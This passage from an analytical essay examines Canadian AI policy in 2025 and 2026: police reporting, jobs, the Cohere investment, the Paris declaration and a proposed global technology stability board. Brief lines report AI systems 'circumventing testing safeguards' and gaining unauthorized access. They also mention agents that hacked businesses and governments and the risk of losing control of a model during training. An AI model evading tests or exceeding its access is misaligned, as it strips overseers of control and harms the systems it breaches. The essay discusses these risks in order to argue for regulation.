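Champagne and the secretary of state responsible for the agency responded to the audit by citing a 100-day service improvement plan that included more online self-service. Solomon does not appear to have responded to the findings on Charlie, which was not in his portfolio.

### Surveillance and reports to the police

The open letter's signatories objected to surveillance by the state as well as by companies. They said police and national security agencies had used AI to expand their surveillance and analytics, and that governments had "consistently attempted to exclude" national security uses from regulation. They also linked AI to wrongful arrests and questionable immigration decisions. AI for All does not address policing. DLA Piper said this omission had drawn criticism because of concerns about facial recognition and predictive policing.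 Solomon's promises on privacy and surveillance pricing concern companies, and he does not appear to have answered the objection about police.

Critics cite Palantir, an American data analysis company, as an example of government secrecy. In *Canada's AI strategy shouldn't include secret Palantir bills*, a June 2026 opinion piece, Vigier argued that the government was already a serious AI customer but "buys American, and it buys quietly". He wanted it to buy Canadian products openly. The article supports the case for disclosure, but it doesn't establish how much Palantir earns from the government or what federal agencies do with its software.

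After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to report threats directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and to review accounts it had flagged earlier. In *OpenAI’s safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren’t AI regulation*, published in The Conversation, Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon (2026) called this a "surveillance substitution", in which companies monitor their users because the government has not regulated AI systems.

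Bélisle-Pipon's argument begins with how OpenAI handled the attacker's account. Human moderators reviewed it, and some wanted to tell the police, but others decided against it under the company's thresholds. OpenAI has since changed those thresholds, but it still sets them itself and the public cannot see them. He concluded that the company would make the same kind of unaccountable decision, only more aggressively. The pledges did not cover how a chatbot should respond when a user's violent ideas escalate, or what tests it must pass before release.

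He also said that people confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private, and warned that the most vulnerable may stop talking about their distress if they expect a company to pass what they say to the police. He acknowledged that nobody had studied this effect. A low threshold for reporting would also lead companies to report many harmless users, since few people who write about violence go on to commit it.

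The case for reporting is still strong when a threat is specific and serious. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account months before eight people died. A report would have given the police a chance to act, though no one can know whether they would have prevented the shooting. Canadian law already limits confidentiality. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that even solicitor-client privilege can be set aside when there is a clear and imminent danger of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. A company that sees such a threat can't reasonably wait for Parliament to pass a bill.

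Bélisle-Pipon would accept some reporting, but he wants Parliament to set the thresholds with advice from mental health professionals, privacy experts and police. He also wants legal duties for the design and testing of the models and an independent body to assess flagged conversations. Geist, by contrast, opposes a legal duty to report users. Under Bill C-34, companies would still choose their own thresholds. Solomon had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the pledges but does not appear to have replied to Bélisle-Pipon's argument.

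### Jobs and the unions

CUPE, Canada's largest union, first took its complaints to Solomon during the strategy consultation. In a letter dated 17 November 2025, national president Mark Hancock thanked him for including a CUPE employee on the task force but said one union was not enough, because AI would affect workers differently in each sector. CUPE (2025) asked him to add more unions and researchers who study AI's effects on work to the task force, and to broaden the membership of the government's permanent Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. Most of the letter repeated the wider complaints about short deadlines and business-friendly questions.

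By June 2026 CUPE was more concerned with AI in the workplace. Osman reported Hancock's warning that without guardrails workers would be managed by "algorithms no one can see or challenge". The union also asked how the government planned to keep AI from replacing employees while pushing firms to adopt it.

Workers replaced by algorithms need notice, severance and perhaps retraining, while those whose shifts or pay depend on software need to know how it works and be able to contest the result. Solomon could not set the rules for either group on his own, because provincial law governs most Canadian workplaces. Parliament can set employment rules for the federal public service and for federally regulated industries such as banking and airlines.

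AI for All contains few such protections. The government acknowledged "hard questions about job security", but DLA Piper found no mention of layoffs caused by AI and no new requirements on severance or retraining for companies that replace workers. The firm also reported that some labour organisations appreciated the government's engagement with workers' concerns but called for stronger regulation and independent oversight.

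Solomon's answer has mostly been new jobs and training. The strategy's target of up to 250,000 jobs includes as many as 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people. The government also promised to assess the training available to mid-career workers. In September 2026, Solomon launched the $13 million National AI Literacy Initiative in Edmonton, with free courses for up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers, according to Friesen (2026), in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*. If it reaches all of them, it will spend about $12 on each. That could pay for access to an introductory online course, but not for retraining someone whose occupation is disappearing, and the courses are only for students and teachers. Solomon does not appear to have answered Hancock's warning about algorithmic management.

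The question of AI and jobs arises most directly in the public service, where the government is cutting staff while investing in AI. The government said the $1 billion technology fund would help make the public service more productive. Ricochet reported that Renée Sieber, who studies government AI adoption at McGill University, warned that chatbots in the federal benefits system could be used to justify further layoffs and could make it harder to tell who is accountable. One of the chatbots already answers staff questions about employment insurance rules. The timing makes Sieber's concern reasonable, but it does not show how many of the cuts, if any, depend on AI. Other unions represent most federal employees, so CUPE's demands are an imperfect guide to what those employees want.

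### Canadian suppliers and the Cohere investment

Solomon has argued since his first weeks as minister that the government should help Canadian technology companies by buying from them. In a speech reported by The Logic, he said a company "validated with a government contract" could attract investment from around the world. AI for All made this a formal aim by calling the government a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI.

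Its purchases have not always matched that aim. Public Services and Procurement Canada hired three firms to work on Procura, a chatbot that helps suppliers with federal procurement. According to Collins (2026), in *Disguise Canadian?*, the department told Parliament that all three were based in Ottawa, but two have their headquarters in Maryland and the third in London. Collins put the cost at $1.2 million, though the amounts listed for each firm add up to about $1 million. Four of the five contracts began before the government's Buy Canadian policy took effect in December 2025.

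The government gave Cohere a much larger sum, $240 million, to expand its computing power. Cohere used the money to help commission a Canadian data centre from CoreWeave, an American company. At the House ethics committee, the Conservative MP Michael Cooper asked Solomon whether the government had known the money would go to a US-based company. Solomon replied that the government was "very proud to have invested" in Cohere. Cooper asked again for a yes or no, and Solomon began by repeating that he was proud, according to openparliament.ca.

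On 29 October 2026, Carney announced that Canada would buy a stake in Cohere for up to $1.6 billion. In return, the company agreed to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and spend at least $1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030. It will also keep its headquarters in Canada. The government will invest in stages and receive regular reports on Cohere's progress, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

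The Conservatives objected to the spending and secrecy around Ottawa's $1.6B investment in Cohere, not to a lack of AI regulation. Adam Chambers asked why Cohere needed public money when it could attract large private investors, and what gap the government was filling. Leslyn Lewis, the party's AI critic, asked how much of the company Canadians would own, what say they would have, and what would happen if it were sold or broke its promises. The Crown corporation that negotiated the deal declined to disclose the terms, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*.

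Cohere was seeking $7 billion at a valuation of $35.7 billion, so based on the published figures, $1.6 billion of ordinary shares would amount to about 4% of the company. A stake that small would not normally let the government block a sale or a move abroad, so any special rights in the contract are important. Paying in stages gives the government some leverage if the terms let it withhold later payments.

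Solomon replied that Canada should give companies reasons to stay. He said entrepreneurs "should not have to leave Canada" to succeed globally, and that the investment gave Canadians a share in Cohere's success. Champagne called Cohere the "poster child" for government investment (Nichols, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*). Keeping jobs and computing power in Canada partly answers Chambers, because it is a public benefit that private investors have little reason to pay for, but it does not answer Lewis's questions about the guarantees.

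Others worry about the government's conflicting roles. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada said the government was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies" (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). Cohere has promised to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. If the institute evaluates one of Cohere's models, it will be judging a product the government has a financial interest in.

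## Advanced AI and Canada's international role, September to December 2026

Canada had an early lead in AI policy. In 2017 it became the first country to produce a national AI strategy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. The strategy was mainly meant to recruit leading researchers. A year later the Université de Montréal published the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, and in 2020 Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI to bring governments and experts together. In November 2023 the British government chose Bengio to lead an international scientific report on the most advanced systems.

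Critics think Canada has since fallen behind. BetaKit reported that researchers and policymakers at the Montréal conference in October 2025 urged the government to catch up with its partners on regulation. Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for consumer protection, told them, "Accountability comes alive through rules." Brian McQuinn, who co-directs a centre on AI and conflict at the University of Regina, was tired of hearing that the technology moved too fast for the law. "How about we just start, at least?" he asked Global News in April 2026.

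Canada led in AI research, ethics and diplomacy, but never in binding law. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act a year before Trudeau's government introduced AIDA. The comparison below draws mainly on Stevenson and da Mota's June 2026 essay, *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules on AI |
|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with binding duties on safety, transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems |
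| United States | Presidential orders on government use and particular sectors |
| China | Centralised rules to protect public safety and align AI with national values |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, which promotes international cooperation and supervised trials |
| Canada | No general AI law; online safety and privacy bills before Parliament |

Stevenson and da Mota overstated the European act's status when they called it "fully in force". Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 at the earliest, and the Commission had already proposed a longer delay. But the duties that matter most for frontier AI, those for developers of general-purpose models, began to apply in August 2025, and Canada has no equivalent.

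### September: a resignation and a proposal

On 3 September 2026, The Logic reported that Solomon would stick with Canada's own AI rules after the United States and technology companies pressed the G20 not to regulate. Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and can make itself more capable. He wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

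Solomon responded the next day that such warnings were not new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). His regulatory examples were the privacy bill and the new digital regulator, neither of which would slow a race between companies to build self-improving systems. His technical example was Bengio's work on safe AI, which is a research programme and not yet a solution.

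Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said the industry should slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Carney told Bloomberg that the world needed a "technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators.

At a conference in Montréal on 16 September, Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". When asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he did not answer directly, but said "We take all the risks seriously" and pointed to the $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. He also announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, Bengio's organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). LawZero is developing a system it calls Scientist AI, which it wants to make trustworthy from the start.

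Solomon discussed the board with G20 countries on 18 September and with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said it would evaluate AI models before companies released them, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

Carney signed a joint statement at the United Nations that same day with leaders of countries including Germany, Norway and South Africa. The 20 signatories warned that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed capability thresholds. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls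 for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

Reporters asked Solomon the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts. He pointed to domestic legislation, including the proposed chatbot rules, and said Canada was taking a "very leading" role by investing $150 million in Bengio's work, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). That was an odd answer from the minister promoting Carney's board, because paying for safety research, though useful, does not bring other governments to an agreement.

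### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, Canada joined a declaration on AI safety and security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with LawZero among the civil society supporters. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has a later list:

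- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

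The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to work on sharing information about serious incidents. Governments would offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

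Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. They promised less on some dangers, such as the risk that someone will strip the safeguards from a model, which they only "acknowledge".

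*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The same complaint came up in Canada. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* included the remark that anyone wondering how well the industry's voluntary standards work should "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

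The critics are right that a company can break these promises without penalty, but the text also creates a particular problem for Canada. The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and to oversight by those authorities. Canada has no authority with that power over frontier models, since the Canadian AI Safety Institute is not a regulator. To carry out what it signed, the government would have to give a public body that power and decide which standards to apply. It could adopt another country's standards, but would still need someone to enforce them.

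### The proposed global board

Solomon gave his fullest account of the board in Vancouver on 10 November. He said many AI products already faced regulation, and that nobody could release an AI medical device without approval. But he said the "alignment problem" at the frontier, where a system "goes rogue" and does something its developers did not expect, was a "real concern". The board would let countries cooperate on testing, evaluating and releasing models and on reporting incidents, according to *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026).

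Solomon did not say whether the board could block a release. The Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, has no such power. It monitors risks and makes recommendations that its members are not legally bound to follow. It has influence because most of its members have central banks and financial regulators that can put them into force at home.

A technology board on the same model could conclude that a system was too dangerous to release, but it would depend on national governments to act. The United States has the most authority over American developers, and Trump has rejected international control. Canada could still keep an unsafe model off its own market if Parliament passed a law allowing it. Without such a law, Canadian officials could take part in a joint evaluation but could not act on the result.

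On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that countries needed to set up the global tech stability board very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

### What safety advocates want

Bengio worries about whether advanced AI can be controlled and about who will control it. In October 2025 he called AI "a game of power", in which the countries or corporations with the most capable systems could dominate others. He warned that if Canada could not compete, its democracy could weaken and its companies could disappear. He blamed lobbying by technology companies for governments' retreat from regulation. In *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*, Hemmadi (2025) reported that his example was Leading the Future, an American political committee with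 more than US$100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates.

Bengio therefore wants Canada and other democracies to build AI together as well as regulate it. His specific proposals on regulation would require developers to:

- disclose their systems' capabilities and risks, the data and resources they use, and their procedures for dealing with problems;
- have independent auditors or insurers assess their products, because regulators lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models.

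Insurers have a financial reason to be careful, since they would lose money if they underestimated a danger. But they use past losses to price risks, and nobody has a record of losses from an AI system that escaped human control. Insurance would probably work better for fraud or cyberattacks than for the worst cases that Bengio describes.

Other proposals go further. Bengio signed an open letter in October 2025 urging a ban on developing superintelligence, and in 2026 he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator.

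The table compares Bengio's main requests, including those he made to Parliament in 2024, with the bill and the Paris declaration.

| Request | Bill C-34 | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose capabilities and risks | In part, through Digital Safety Plans | Yes, but voluntary |
| Independent assessment | Audits by the new commission | Voluntary and qualified |
| Show that a system is safe before full training and release | No | No |
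| International treaty | No | Cooperation without legal force |

Chatbot rules cannot fill these gaps because they deal with what a service does to its users. A frontier model can be dangerous before it has users, since a developer might lose control of it during training, or staff might use it inside the company for months before the public hears of it. A crisis protocol for a suicidal teenager is valuable, but it would not stop an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, from breaking into a computer system. Agents have already tried to hack businesses and governments, and Scott reported that some succeeded.

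Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, is wary of letting the largest developers shape the rules. On a panel with Solomon in September, he said it was a red flag that Amodei had asked for looser American antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. He accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them" and dismissed estimates of a 10% chance of extinction as a "gut vibe check".

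He is right that these percentages are not measurements, though Hubinger had presented his as a personal view. But a made-up number does not show that the danger is small. The worry about large companies writing rules to suit themselves is more serious, and it also applies to Cohere, which competes with Anthropic and was about to receive a large federal investment. Requiring independent assessment would reduce the problem, as long as the companies did not choose the standards.

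### The case for coordination

Solomon has described his policy as a middle course. In October 2025 he said the United States and China saw any regulation as a constraint on their security and industry, while critics called Europe's model "too stifling on innovation". Geist (2025) had warned him in May that he could not "sit on the fence" between the American and European approaches.

So far Solomon has mostly avoided choosing. In December 2025 he signed agreements with the European Union on AI and digital credentials and stressed Canada's broad alignment with the EU (Osman, 2025, *Canada signs deals to join forces with EU on AI*), but he did not adopt the EU's law. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, said AIDA had been "edging more towards the European model". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the policy that replaced it has three parts: more Canadian-controlled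 computing power, laws against specific harms, and coalitions on particular issues.

Tyler Stevenson and Matthew da Mota, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued in more detail against a separate Canadian regime. A company that wants 450 million European customers has little choice but to follow European rules. Canada's market is too small to exert that pressure, so separate Canadian requirements might only add costs for Canadian firms. More than 98% of Canadian technology firms are small or micro-sized, and 85% have fewer than ten employees.

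Stevenson and da Mota suggested that Canada help connect the rules that other countries already have. Regulators could accept each other's assessments, share documentation templates, and let a company test a product against several countries' rules at once. They still wanted domestic rules where Canada's circumstances required them, including for online harms, Indigenous data and government use of AI.

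This is a good argument against making a ten-person company fill in more forms, but it applies much less to frontier AI. Parliament could limit a frontier law to developers above a high threshold of computing power or capability, which would exempt almost every Canadian firm. The largest developers already have compliance teams and must follow European rules. Canada would still need its own law if it coordinated with other countries. Even if it recognised a European safety assessment, some Canadian authority would have to require the assessment and act when a company failed it.

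Bengio agrees with part of their argument, telling The Logic that "Canada is too small by itself to have an influence." A frontier AI law that closely followed those of Canada's allies could satisfy both him and the two researchers.

### Whether Solomon's position changed

Solomon's position on international rules changed in substance. In June 2025 he treated American and Chinese resistance as a reason not to regulate alone. CKOM reported that in December 2025 he wanted the G7 to find common ground but added that "every country is going to chart its own path". By late 2026 he was promoting an international body to test models before release, despite Trump's open opposition, and the government had signed a declaration calling for compliance with safety standards. The idea for the body came from Carney, so the change was as much the government's as Solomon's.

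At home, Solomon mostly changed his emphasis. He talked more about rogue systems and less about over-indexing, but he kept offering the same privacy bill, digital regulator and safety institute. In early September he also announced voluntary principles for data centres, which the federal government would not enforce. The extra money for LawZero was new, but it pays for research and places no duties on other developers.

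His two positions are compatible if he sees an international agreement as the first step towards a Canadian law, which would fit his old objection to acting alone. But negotiating the board could take years, and he told reporters in December that the matter was urgent. He has not proposed a law requiring companies to have frontier models tested before releasing them in Canada.
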